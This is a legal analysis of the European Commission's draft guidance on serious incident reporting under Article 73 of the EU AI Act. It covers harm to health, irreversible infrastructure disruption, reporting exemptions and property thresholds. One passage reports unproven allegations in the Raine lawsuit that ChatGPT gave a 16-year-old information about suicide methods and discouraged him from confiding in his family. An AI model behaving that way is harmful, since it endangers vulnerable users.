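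The provider, by contrast, largely determines the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, promotional materials and technical documentation. A provider could write narrow instructions, for example that a radiologist must examine every scan before looking at the software's result, and then treat each departure from them as user error. The reference to promotional materials partly guards against this, because a provider that advertises its tool as a way to halve reading times can hardly treat faster reading as user error.

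People also tend to defer to automated advice, which is known as automation bias. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe how over-reliance can lead people to act on an incorrect AI response even when it contradicts what they know. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency, and it mentions systems that give recommendations in particular. The legislators therefore anticipated mistakes such as a radiologist accepting a false "clear" result, which makes it difficult to call one an "unexpected error". The Commission's own examples support this, because they also involve doctors who trusted a wrong output. If that trust were an excluded error, paragraph 14 would exclude most of the cases that paragraph 13 covers.

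The draft is less clear about mixed causes. Suppose the software misses the tumour and the radiologist also skips a second reading that the hospital requires. If either failure had been avoided, the patient would have received treatment in time, so both are causes under the but-for test. The Commission excludes incidents "due to" unexpected user error, but does not say whether the error must be the only cause. The exclusion should apply only when it is, because the authority has a reason to hear about a system failure whatever the user did. If the system worked properly and only the user was at fault, there is usually no incident or malfunctioning of the AI system in the first place, as when a nurse uploads the wrong patient's scan and the software analyses it correctly.

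Medical device law handles user error more usefully. It counts an error as an incident when the device's ergonomic features caused it, so a confusing screen is the manufacturer's concern even if a more careful nurse would have read it correctly. The Commission quotes this definition in a footnote but does not adopt it. Under the AI Act, the provider decides, at least initially, whether an error was the user's, and it has an obvious interest in finding that it was. The exclusion also covers the first cases of a new kind of misuse, because misuse is unexpected until it has happened a few times, so an early warning is lost.

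The European Commission asked respondents whether they agreed with the examples of incidents and of indirect causation, but none of the 38 numbered questions in its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* is about paragraph 14. Respondents could raise the exclusion only by submitting a borderline case of their own. AFME submitted two, but used them to complain about overlapping laws.

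## When is harm to a person's health serious?

Limb (a) covers every death that an AI system leads to. Any other harm to health must be "serious", which the Act does not define. In paragraph 15 of the draft guidance, the European Commission gives six examples of what serious harm "can include". It says in a footnote that guidance on medical devices inspired them.

That guidance is MDCG 2023-3, *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of representatives of all the member states. It explains, among other things, when a device maker must report a "serious deterioration" in someone's health. It is not legally binding, and its cover page states that it does not reflect the Commission's official position.

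The Commission cites the second revision of MDCG 2023-3, from January 2025, but the list of serious health harms dates from the original of February 2023. The first revision extended the guidance to laboratory tests and added examples. Casus Consulting's *MDCG 2023-3 Rev. 1* (2024) lists its main changes, and none of them is to the health list. *Second revision to MDCG 2023-3 Guidance document released* (Van Garsse, 2025) reports that the second revision made only "minor clarifications", which concern a reporting database and a deadline for authorities. The Commission itself therefore seems to have introduced the differences between the 2023 list and its draft guidance.

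| Harm | MDCG | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening illness or injury | Listed | Same |
| Permanent or temporary impairment of a body structure or function | Includes impairments leading to diagnosed psychological trauma | Trauma not mentioned |
| Condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay | Listed | Same |
| Medical or surgical intervention to prevent either of the first two | Examples include unplanned treatment and a significantly longer operation | Same |
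| Disease | Chronic disease | Chronic disease or serious psychological disease |
| Harm to a foetus | Distress, death, congenital abnormality or birth defects | Same |

Most of these items are older than MDCG 2023-3. The Medical Device Regulation has a very similar list for clinical studies, in Article 2(58), but there the impairment must be *permanent*. The Regulation uses "temporary" in its definition of a serious incident, which covers a "temporary or permanent serious deterioration" in health, so even temporary harm must be serious. MDCG added "temporary" to the list of examples without "serious" next to it, and the Commission copied that wording.

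### A low bar

Suppose an AI system that controls a lift closes the doors on a passenger's hand, and the passenger can't grip anything with it for a week. That is a temporary impairment of a body function. If a doctor prevents the impairment by treating the hand straight away, the fourth item applies instead. It covers unplanned treatment to prevent either of the first two, so on a literal reading, one visit to a doctor by one person is enough to make the harm serious.

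The fourth item also brings some near misses back into the definition. If a dispatcher corrects a misranked emergency call but the ambulance still arrives late, the patient may need an extra operation to prevent permanent heart damage. The operation counts as serious harm even if the patient recovers fully. This item matters less in device law because a manufacturer must assess what might have happened without the intervention, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026) explains. Under the AI Act, whether the provider has to report can depend on this item.

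The Commission's examples show what serious harm "can include", so they don't have to be read literally. A life-threatening injury is always serious. A temporary impairment can be, as when someone loses their sight for a month, but a sore hand usually isn't. Article 3(49) requires the harm to be serious, and the Commission's list cannot remove that requirement. Other EU laws set more precise thresholds. The regulation on air accident investigations counts an injury as serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital or is one of several listed types, which include most fractures. EU statistics on workplace accidents leave out non-fatal accidents that cause three days' absence or less.

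A low threshold for reporting may prevent worse injuries, because the technical fault that crushes one person's finger could crush another's skull. But providers must also investigate every serious incident, and the Commission itself warns against reports that require no action from the authorities. The Commission could keep the list and add that a temporary impairment must be considerable, with a number of days as a guide.

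An injury to one person should be able to count as serious harm, even if the medical bill is small. Footnote 7 of the draft seems to suggest otherwise. Under it, anyone judging whether harm is serious should normally consider how large and widespread the harm is and its monetary value. The Commission attached the footnote to the first word of the health list, so a provider could argue that an injury to one person lacks the necessary scale. But the Act refers to serious harm to "a person's health", in the singular, and all the items on the list can happen to one person.

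Affecting many people does little to make a minor harm serious. If a faulty system gives 400 people a mild headache, no single person has suffered serious harm. The OECD's definition includes harm to "groups of people", but limb (a) does not. Scale is most useful in borderline cases, such as when many people have the same temporary impairment and a provider is unsure whether to report it. Monetary value is a poor measure of harm to health. If it included lost earnings, a surgeon's broken wrist would count as more serious than a cleaner's. The footnote would make more sense in the part of the guidance on property.

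### Psychological harm

The Act does not distinguish between physical and mental health. The 2023 device guidance mentions psychological trauma only in brackets, as a possible result of a bodily impairment. In its draft, the European Commission deleted the brackets and added "serious psychological disease" as a separate example. The draft's test for seriousness is whether the illness "impairs a person from significant life activities", and it counts coping with everyday life among these.

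The draft is wider than the device guidance because it does not require physical injury, but it still requires a disease. Fear, grief or humiliation would not be enough, however intense. The draft does not specify how long the disease must last, whether a doctor must have diagnosed it or how badly it must affect the person. "Impairs from" could mean that someone can no longer work or look after themselves, or only that they find it harder.

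The second reading would make almost every diagnosed depression serious. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, the ICD-11, requires that a depressive episode significantly impair a person's functioning, or that the person maintain it only with considerable extra effort. If the Commission wants "serious" to exclude milder episodes, it needs to specify a degree of impairment.

The test works less well for delusions. Someone who becomes convinced over weeks of conversation that a chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission may still go to work, cook and pay the rent. The DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, describes delusional disorder as a condition in which functioning is not markedly impaired apart from the effects of the delusion itself. Such a person might meet the Commission's test only after giving up their job or cutting off their family, which would be too late for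 an early warning.

Self-harm is an act, not a disease, so whether it counts as serious usually depends on the physical criteria in the list. An injury qualifies if it needs hospital treatment or endangers life. Suicidal thoughts without an injury would count only as part of a disease that impairs functioning.

Purely psychological harm is better judged by the Commission's test for psychological disease, which requires the disease to be serious, than as a "temporary impairment of a body function". The World Health Organization classifies mental functions such as sleep and attention as body functions, so a few nights of poor sleep could count as such an impairment. But if that were enough, the Commission would have had no reason to require a psychological disease to be serious.

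### The Raine lawsuit

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant over several months, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its response that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that his misuse of the product had contributed to any harm. Adam's death is undisputed, but the other details of what happened are each side's claims to the court, not findings.

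Adam's death would clearly meet limb (a) if ChatGPT led to it, because limb (a) doesn't require a death to be assessed for seriousness. If he had survived with a serious injury, the physical items would probably apply. The contested question is whether ChatGPT led to the death. OpenAI's argument about misuse resembles the exclusion for unexpected use in paragraph 14 of the draft guidance, but it would be weak under that paragraph because a company that offers a conversational product to hundreds of millions of people can foresee that some of them will discuss suicide with it.

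Even if a court accepted every allegation, Article 73 would not require a report if the same death happened in Europe. The article covers only high-risk systems, and a system does not become high-risk because it has seriously harmed someone. The high-risk uses in Annex III include emotion recognition, but not general conversation or emotional support. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so responding to sad messages with sympathy does not make a chatbot high-risk, although a voice assistant designed to detect sadness in someone's voice might be.

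If a provider sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression, the chatbot will normally be a medical device, so the provider must report harm to patients under device law instead of Article 73. The *Report on adverse event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* gives British regulators' examples of serious incidents with digital mental health products, including an incorrect AI assessment that leads to inappropriate treatment and a fault in virtual reality therapy that causes adverse psychological effects.

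A therapy app and a general assistant can therefore have the same conversation with the same depressed teenager, but because their intended purposes differ, only the therapy app's provider has to report any resulting harm as an incident with a device. This gap comes from the Act's list of high-risk uses, so it remains however "serious" is interpreted. Other parts of the Act may still apply to a general assistant. The Act bans some kinds of harmful manipulation, and OpenAI has separate duties for the models behind ChatGPT.

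### Three cases

Software that analyses head scans in an emergency department misses a small bleed in the brain and marks the scan as clear. The doctor sends the patient home. Two days later the patient collapses, has surgery and spends nine days in hospital.

A missed diagnosis is not on the list of serious harms. MDCG treats it as a source of indirect harm, so whether the harm is serious depends on what happened to the patient afterwards. Here the bleed became life-threatening and the patient needed surgery and a hospital stay, any one of which would make the harm serious. If a radiologist had spotted the bleed ten minutes later and treatment had started on time, there would have been no serious harm. Under device law, the manufacturer would probably have to report the incident in both cases.

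Under device law, manufacturers also report some expected errors as trends instead of one by one. According to Casus Consulting, the 2024 revision of the guidance treats wrong laboratory test results as expected if the manufacturer has documented and quantified them and they are acceptable given the benefits. Article 73 has no such provision. If call-ranking software outside device law mistakes a stroke for a migraine and the caller suffers lasting damage, the provider must report that case individually, even if its documentation gives an accurate error rate.

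A camera-guided robot arm fails to recognise a worker and hits her on the head. She has a concussion, and the hospital keeps her overnight for observation. Three days later she feels fine.

On the Commission's list this is serious harm, because her condition required hospitalisation and the list sets no minimum stay. One night would not meet the air accident regulation's 48-hour criterion. The result also depends on the hospital, since a doctor elsewhere might have sent her home with a relative to watch her. The provider would then have had to rely on the vaguer item on temporary impairment. Hospital admission is an odd basis for a reporting duty because it can depend on how many beds are free, but it is easy to verify.

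The robot's maker will probably not have to report the injury under Article 73 anyway. The Commission's draft guidance names machinery as an example of a product whose AI falls under the duty, but it was written when machinery was in Section A of Annex I. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus has since moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B, and the draft guidance says that AI systems embedded in Section B products are outside Article 73. The Omnibus left lifts, another of the draft's examples, in Section A. The same concussion would therefore be reportable if a high-risk AI system in a lift caused it after the duty takes effect for such products in August 2028.

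Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object to the change. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to help the driver find out why. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to machinery law, and Ståhl and Romani call the period until then a limbo. The change's effect on incident reporting depends on whether those safeguards include a reporting duty as strict as the one in Article 73.

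**A depressive episode treated at home.** A warehouse uses AI software to monitor its workers' performance, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. For two months, the software misreads scanner data and wrongly rates one worker as the slowest on her shift. Her manager warns her repeatedly that she may lose her job. She develops depression, her doctor prescribes medication, and she is off work for six weeks without going to hospital.

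Her depression is serious harm under the Commission's test because it is a disease and has kept her from working, which is surely a significant life activity. It doesn't matter that she was treated at home, because a hospital stay is a separate item on the list. If she had managed, with effort, to keep working and seeing friends, the answer would depend on how much impairment the test requires. Either way, the provider would have to consider whether the false ratings caused her depression or she would have become ill without them.

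The software provider may never learn of a worker's depression. Her employer, the deployer, is supposed to tell the provider about serious incidents, but it may know only that she is ill. In Germany, for example, the sick note for the employer does not state the diagnosis. An employer would easily notice a night in hospital after an accident at work, but the provider will probably hear about the depression only if the worker complains or sues.

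## When is a disruption of critical infrastructure both serious and irreversible?

Limb (b) is the hardest of the four to meet, although a provider is far more likely to learn of a blackout than of one worker's depression. The disruption must be "serious and irreversible", and engineers eventually repair or replace almost everything that breaks. Article 73 also contains exemptions that, as the Commission reads them, would spare providers of nearly all infrastructure AI from reporting under limb (b).

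### What critical infrastructure is

Article 3(62) of the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER Directive), a 2022 law on keeping essential services running through accidents, attacks and natural disasters. Article 2(4) of the directive defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system that "is necessary for the provision of an essential service". An essential service is one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment.

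Critical infrastructure can be just part of an asset or network, such as a single transformer that the power supply depends on. The same power company's billing software probably isn't critical infrastructure, since electricity can still flow if billing fails. The directive's annex lists 11 sectors, including energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water and food. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the "critical entities" in these sectors, which are the operators with special duties under the directive. But the definition of critical infrastructure depends on what the infrastructure does, not on whether a member state has identified its operator as a critical entity.

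Article 73 covers only high-risk AI, and the list of high-risk uses in infrastructure is much shorter than the list of critical infrastructure sectors. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, a law firm's copy of the relevant recital, names safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not mention railways, airports or satellites. Even in the listed sectors, much of the software is not a safety component. The European Commission treats a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support shutdown decisions as a safety component, but not one that forecasts electricity demand while other systems handle safety.

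The Omnibus has since narrowed the term "safety component" because, according to recital 7, the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the amended Article 6, software that serves only purposes such as efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A demand forecast could therefore be a safety component if a wrong figure would endanger people.

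### Signs of a serious disruption

The Act sets no threshold for seriousness, but the European Commission gives three examples in its draft guidance. A disruption is serious if it might result in an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, including through serious harm to basic supplies or to a core function of the state. It is also serious if it involves the destruction of key infrastructure or a "disruption in social and economic activities".

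The first example adapts the wording of *Recital 33*, which concerns the crimes and threats for which police may use live facial recognition. The recital requires that the disruption "would result" in an imminent threat, but the European Commission changed this to "might result". A threat to one person is enough. Read literally, the example would make a short power cut in a village serious, because it might endanger somebody who depends on a ventilator at home.

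The third example is even broader. Recital 55 refers to "appreciable disruptions in the ordinary conduct of social and economic activities", but the Commission left out "appreciable". Without that word, a traffic light failure lasting one afternoon would count, because people get to work late and shops lose customers. Nearly every infrastructure failure would pass this test, so it does little to distinguish the serious ones.

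The CER Directive has more useful criteria. To judge whether a disruption is significant, an operator must consider the number and proportion of users affected, the duration, and the size and isolation of the affected area. When governments identify critical entities, they must also consider how much other sectors depend on the service and whether alternatives exist. By these criteria, 300 households without power for two hours would not be a serious disruption, but 300 households on an island whose only cable is out for three weeks might be. The Commission refers to the directive for "orientation" but doesn't list these criteria, though it could copy them.

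The Commission also uses the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity as a guide. Under NIS2, essential and important entities (mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors) must notify the authorities of an incident that has caused severe operational disruption or could cause it. The Commission treats an incident that has caused such disruption as serious under the AI Act if an AI system caused the disruption and the disruption is irreversible. It does not mention incidents that only could cause disruption, which fits the Act's exclusion of near misses.

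### Why most outages fail the test

Because the threshold for seriousness is so low, the word "irreversible" excludes more disruptions than "serious" does. In November 2026, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The authorities have not attributed the fault to AI. If an AI system had caused the same fault in Europe, the disruption would clearly have been serious, but it would not have been irreversible, because aircraft could take off again once the network worked. Some passengers missed things they can never get back, but limb (b) concerns the disruption of the infrastructure, not its consequences for travellers.

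The blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut off power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, would also fail the irreversibility condition, since the grid operators had restored the supply by the next morning. It affected tens of millions of people, but a disruption must be irreversible to qualify, regardless of how many people it affects or how large the economic loss is.

A disruption can also be irreversible but not serious. Suppose an AI system in a waterworks runs a custom-built pump until it is beyond repair. A replacement will take two years, but the waterworks has two other pumps and nobody loses water. Unless the pump counts as "key infrastructure", the provider has nothing to report under limb (b).

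A destroyed transformer is the standard example of a disruption that could be both serious and irreversible. Suppose AI software that controls voltage overloads a substation's transformer until the transformer burns out. The substation serves a town of 40,000 people, and the grid company can supply only part of the town by other routes, so it rations electricity all winter. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and buyers have recently had to wait two years or more. This disruption is serious, but whether it is irreversible depends on whether that word covers the loss of equipment that takes years to replace.

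### Can "irreversible" mean "takes years to replace"?

The European Commission thinks it can. It lists five things to consider:

- Someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or the disruption has destroyed specialised equipment that is not readily available.
- Water, soil or air is contaminated.
- Essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, are lost or corrupted and nobody can reliably restore them.
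- A critical node, such as a rail junction or power substation, is permanently out of action, and repairing or replacing it would take years.
- A satellite is lost, along with its orbital slot or frequency, and a replacement typically takes years.

In ordinary English, something is irreversible if nobody can undo it, and the French version of the Act uses the equally strict word *irréversible*. Only one of the five items, the lost records, clearly meets that standard. A grid company can replace a transformer, for example, and a space agency can replace a satellite.

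But on the literal reading, limb (b) would cover almost nothing, because people need infrastructure and nearly always rebuild it. EU courts tend to avoid interpretations that deprive a provision of its effect, and the legislators presumably did not set the shortest deadline in Article 73 for events that hardly ever happen. The final text kept "irreversible" although Parliament wanted to delete it, which suggests that the legislators wanted a strict condition. "Takes years to replace" is still strict, since it excludes the Iberian blackout and the grounded flights, and probably more than 99% of all power cuts. The Commission's reading of "irreversible" is therefore defensible, even if it is looser than the word's ordinary meaning.

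Its list is less consistent than its general idea. Two of the items refer to years, but the first item, on rebuilding physical infrastructure, and the item on contamination have no minimum period. If a water main bursts and workers replace 20 metres of pipe in three days, they have rebuilt physical infrastructure, but surely nobody would call the disruption irreversible. Contamination can also be brief or lasting. A treatment plant that adds too much chlorine can flush the pipes within a day, whereas a polluted aquifer can remain unusable for decades. These two items make sense only if the reader assumes that they also refer to years.

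The Act requires an irreversible *disruption*, but most of the list describes irreversible *damage*. A registry office that loses its birth records and has no backup can't recover them, but it may reopen on Monday and register new births. If a grid company can route power around a burnt-out substation, customers may have electricity again in six hours, even though replacing the equipment takes three years.

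The answer depends on whether one looks at the whole grid or only the substation. The grid's operation was disrupted for six hours and the substation's for three years, and part of a network can itself be critical infrastructure. The Commission seems to look at the part, since it counts the loss of a single "critical node". This makes the reports more useful, because the same software could destroy a transformer in a town that has no other supply. Under this reading, a disruption that most customers never noticed could also be irreversible. It would then be serious only if the substation is "key infrastructure", a term the Commission does not define.

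On either view, the result can depend on whether the customer has spare parts. The same software mistake would cause a reversible disruption at a grid company that installs a spare transformer from its depot in nine days, but an irreversible one at a company that has no spare and waits three years for a replacement. Delivery times also change with the market, so the same failure could be reportable in a year of shortages but not a few years later. The Commission could make the test easier to apply by setting a period, such as by treating a disruption as irreversible if the operator cannot restore normal operation within a year. Any such period would be somewhat arbitrary, but an engineer could tell the provider whether the operator can meet it.

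Several of the examples also have little to do with Article 73. Satellites are not on the list of high-risk infrastructure uses, and the annex to the CER Directive covers only ground-based infrastructure for space. Rail is not on the list either, and the AI in trains belongs to a group of products outside Article 73. A power substation and a landing station for undersea cables are better examples, since electricity and digital infrastructure are on the list.

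### When nobody knows yet

The two-day deadline is often too short to find out whether equipment is beyond repair. Suppose the transformer burns out on a Monday and the provider hears of it the same day, but the manufacturer's inspectors cannot open it until the following week. The European Commission recommends submitting an incomplete initial report in such cases. The provider could state in this report that its software probably caused the failure and that the extent of the damage is unknown.

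The following week, the inspectors may find that the transformer only needs new windings, which will take five weeks. In that case the disruption was reversible and was never a serious incident under limb (b), which the provider can explain in its complete report. The provider would still have to consider limb (d), because harm to property doesn't have to be irreversible to count under that limb.

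The Act does not clearly require the initial report. Article 73(3), in the text on the Future of Life Institute's page, sets the two-day limit for a serious incident "as defined in" limb (b), which covers only irreversible disruption. Article 73(2) allows for uncertainty only about the link between the AI system and the incident. A provider could therefore argue that its two days begin when the inspectors give their verdict. This would be risky, because a court might decide that they began on the Monday, which would make the report late. An unnecessary initial report is a small burden on the provider, so the Commission's advice is sensible even though its legal basis is weak.

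Article 73(5) sets no date for the complete report, but the CER Directive requires the substation's operator to notify its authority within 24 hours and, where relevant, send a detailed report within a month. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

### The exemption for providers that already report elsewhere

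Article 73(9) addresses the risk of duplicate reports under these other laws. For Annex III systems, "providers that are subject to" EU laws with equivalent reporting obligations have to report only incidents under limb (c), which are infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. The exemption covers incidents under limb (b), as well as deaths, injuries and damage to property and the environment.

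The European Commission concludes that the duty to report incidents with any infrastructure AI in point 2 of Annex III "only applies to the violation of fundamental rights". It reasons that electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure are subject to the CER Directive and to NIS2, which both require incident reports.

On this reading, the maker of load-shedding software, which decides where to cut electricity in a shortage, would have to report that its product unlawfully discriminates against poor neighbourhoods. If the same product destroyed a substation, the company would not have to report anything under Article 73. In the Commission's other water and energy example, software ranks pipe replacements using a variable that correlates with ethnicity, and so delays access to safe water for disadvantaged groups. The duty would likewise cover that discrimination,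 but not the poisoning of a whole district because the software missed a corroded main.

### Is the operator's duty equivalent to the provider's?

The Commission's conclusion depends on a change of wording. The Act refers to *providers* subject to equivalent obligations, but the draft guidance refers to *systems* subject to them. The difference matters because the CER Directive imposes its reporting duty on the operator. Selling a voltage controller to a grid company does not make a software company a critical entity. Unless some other law requires the software company to report, it is not a provider "subject to" an equivalent obligation.

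Article 73(10) supports this reading. It exempts AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, without mentioning the provider's other duties. The legislators therefore knew how to exempt a whole type of system, but in Article 73(9) they chose a condition that depends on the provider. Device law also imposes its reporting duty on the manufacturer, who will usually be the AI provider too, so the company that knows the software still has a duty to report despite the exemption for medical devices.

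The Commission's approach has some merit, because the operator's duties are in some ways stricter than Article 73. Operators must begin reporting within 24 hours, and their duties cover incidents that only have the potential to disrupt services, with no requirement of irreversibility. An infrastructure authority will therefore hear of far more events, and sooner, than a market surveillance authority would under limb (b). In a blackout, the operator's report is probably the more urgent of the two.

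But the two reports serve different purposes. Suppose a company sells the same voltage controller to 25 grid operators in nine countries, and it destroys a transformer in Portugal. The operator notifies the Portuguese infrastructure authority, which can help to restore the supply but may not know that the other 24 operators use the same controller. Under the CER Directive, the authority must alert any other countries the incident affects, and it must inform the European Commission if the incident has or might have a significant impact on services in six or more member states. Neither duty would apply here, because a burnt-out transformer in one town doesn't affect other countries.

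A report under Article 73 would reach the Commission through the national authorities, and the provider would have to investigate and correct its software. Those duties follow from the report, so a provider that need not report does not have them under that article. The operator must include available information on the cause in its notification, but may know only that the controller behaved strangely. The company that trained the controller has the code, the test results and the list of customers.

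Some events would fall outside both sets of duties. Suppose grid software switches a power line back on while a technician is working on it. The technician dies, but no customer loses electricity. The death falls under limb (a), but because no essential service was disrupted, the operator may not have to notify anyone under the CER Directive. National workplace law will normally require the employer, but not the software company, to report the accident. If the exemption applied to the software company, that company would not have to report a death that its product caused.

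A duty on the operator is therefore not equivalent to one on the provider, and this follows from the wording of Article 73(9) alone. The exemption works well when the operator and provider are the same organisation. A grid company that develops its own controller is both the AI provider and the entity that reports under the CER Directive or NIS2, so a second report from it would add less. The exemption is harder to apply to a cloud company, because NIS2 requires it to report mainly failures of its own services. If it sells AI software that runs on a customer's computers, NIS2 might not require it to report a failure there. The better view is that the exemption applies only if the provider's other reporting obligation covers the incident in question, although Article 73(9) does not say so explicitly.

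The Commission's premise is also partly wrong. Article 8 of the CER Directive exempts banks, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure from its reporting duty, so for digital infrastructure the Commission can rely only on NIS2. Neither law covers every operator in the other sectors. A village water company may be too small for NIS2, and its government may not have identified it as critical under the CER Directive. The draft guidance would still exempt the company's software supplier, so nobody would have to report the incident.

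### Two paragraphs that point the other way

In paragraphs 17 and 18 of the draft guidance, the European Commission explains when a disruption reported under NIS2 "should also be considered a serious incident" under the AI Act. In paragraph 60, it writes that providers of infrastructure AI need not report such incidents, because NIS2 already applies. This seems odd, because the Commission would then have explained in detail how to recognise an incident that hardly anyone has to report. In paragraph 64, it adds to the confusion by writing that reporting duties under NIS2 might overlap with those under the AI Act and promising clarification later.

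The wording of Article 73(9) largely resolves the conflict. Paragraph 17 concerns an AI provider that has itself reported an incident under NIS2. Another reporting law binds that provider, so the exemption can apply, in which case the provider reports only under limb (c). Paragraph 18 concerns a provider that learns that someone else, such as a grid company, has reported an incident that the provider's AI system caused. If no equivalent law binds the provider, the exemption does not apply, and the provider must report an irreversible disruption under limb (b). Paragraph 18 is therefore correct and useful, and the Commission should limit paragraphs 57 and 60 to providers that have their own reporting duties.

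Until it does, a software company could rely on those paragraphs to justify not reporting an incident. A national authority might struggle to fine a company for following the Commission's published draft advice, although that advice does not bind the courts.

### Which systems must report what

The same question arises in finance but matters less there. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial entities to report major IT incidents. The European Commission concludes that providers of credit-scoring and insurance-pricing systems need to report incidents only under limb (c) "insofar" as the systems "are considered financial entities". An AI system can't be a financial entity, so the Commission presumably means that the provider must be one, as the Act requires. The exemption would then cover a bank's own scoring software but not a software company's.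 Limb (c) matters most for credit scoring anyway, since credit scoring rarely causes deaths or damages infrastructure, but for infrastructure AI the exemption removes the limbs that matter most.

The table compares the Act's wording with the Commission's reading, on the assumption that NIS2, the CER Directive and DORA count as equivalent when they require the provider itself to report the incident.

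| High-risk AI system | Limbs to report under the Act's wording | Limbs to report under the draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure AI that a grid or water company developed for itself | (c) only | (c) only |
| Infrastructure AI from a software company with no equivalent duty | All four | (c) only |
| Credit-scoring or insurance-pricing AI that a bank or insurer developed | (c) only | (c) only |
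| The same AI from a software company outside DORA's reporting duty | All four | All four, apparently |
| Recruitment, exam-scoring and most other Annex III systems | All four | All four |
| Medical devices and their safety components (Annex I, Section A) | (c) only | (c) only |
| Lifts, toys, pressure equipment and other Section A products | All four | All four |
| Motor vehicles, aviation, marine equipment and machinery (Annex I, Section B) | None | None, except that the draft still lists machinery in Section A |

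Reports on infrastructure AI go to national authorities even if the provider also developed the general-purpose model inside it. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the Omnibus, legislators excluded these systems from the AI Office's sole supervision of AI systems built on their provider's own model. Reports of rights infringements involving exempt medical devices can go to a different recipient, because each member state chooses which national authority receives them.

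Under the amended Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act apply to products in Section B, and Article 73 is not one of them. If the AI in a car fails to recognise a cyclist and the car kills her, the AI Act does not require the manufacturer to report the death, although vehicle law may. The EU legislators moved machinery into this group because two sets of rules might overlap, according to the recital quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The exclusion applies only to the product itself, so it does not cover a separate AI system that controls a city's traffic lights, which is infrastructure AI under Annex III.

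Limb (b) still applies most clearly to Section A products, because Article 73(9) exempts only providers of Annex III systems. Suppose a high-risk AI system is a safety component of a pressure vessel at a gas compressor station. It fails, the vessel explodes, and the station will take three years to rebuild. Even under the Commission's reading, the provider must report the incident within two days. If software that controls the gas network had caused the same explosion, the Commission would not require its provider to report it under limb (b).

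## When is harm to property or the environment serious?

A grid company may face a €900,000 repair bill and five weeks without a burnt-out transformer, even if the transformer only needs new windings. Limb (d), "serious harm to property or the environment", can cover this damage even though it is reversible, and the provider then has 15 days to report it instead of two.

The Act does not define "serious harm" or "property". The European Commission's draft guidance gives separate criteria for harm to property and harm to the environment. The property criteria include the draft's only numerical threshold for severity, 5% of the purchase price. Read literally, they would make a broken umbrella reportable but not €400,000 of damage to a sufficiently expensive office building.

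### The property criteria

Paragraph 27 of the draft lists five things to take into account:

- The economic impact, including the cost of repair or replacement.
- The cultural or historical significance of the property.
- How far the loss affects people's livelihoods or everyday lives.
- Whether the damage is permanent or somebody can repair it fully.
- Knock-on effects, for example on the surrounding area or related operations.

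Most of these are factors to weigh. If the doors of an AI-controlled lift crush a street musician's violin, the lost income is a reason to report the incident, even if the violin was cheap. If the violin dates from the 18th century, its history is another reason. If a restorer can repair it perfectly, that is a reason against reporting.

The item on economic impact also contains a rule that damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The amount of damage, the repair cost and the loss of value "are not decisive", but should "in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". The 5% is a floor, so exceeding it does not by itself make damage serious. For a lift that cost €60,000, the floor is €3,000. Replacing scratched panels for €4,000 exceeds it, but the lift still carries passengers, so the damage does not meet the rule. A broken motor that stops the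 lift and costs €9,000 does meet it. The law firm Freshfields also reads the rule as requiring both the loss of use and the 5% figure.

It is less clear whether a temporary loss of use makes the harm serious. "Can no longer be used" might mean permanently, or only until someone repairs the property. The second reading fits better, because the cost of repair would hardly matter if only irreparable property counted. If the transformer cost €3 million, the new windings would be 30% of its price, and five weeks out of service would probably be enough.

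### The umbrella and the office building

If the same lift doors crush a €20 umbrella, nobody can use it any more, and the damage is 100% of the purchase price. That meets both parts of the rule, so the lift's provider would have to report the incident and investigate it. German criminal courts use a similar loss-of-use test to decide whether somebody has destroyed an object, whatever it was worth. The test works for that purpose, but not for deciding whether the loss is serious.

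Suppose an AI safety component fails in the heating plant of an office building and a pressure vessel bursts. The damage comes to €400,000, and the tenants can't return for two months. The building is unusable during that time, but the damage is only 4% of the €10 million the owner paid for it.

| Property | Purchase price | Damage | Share of price | Above the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | €20 | €20 | 100% | Yes |
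| Office building, bought last year | €10 million | €400,000 | 4% | No |
| The same building, if the owner bought it in 1985 | €2 million | €400,000 | 20% | Yes |
| The building's heating plant by itself | €300,000 | €300,000 | 100% | Yes |

The third row shows a problem with using the purchase price. The explosion and the repairs are the same, but the result changes because one owner bought decades earlier. An inherited house may have no purchase price, and a medieval church has none. The current value or replacement cost would be a better basis, although the provider would need an estimate.

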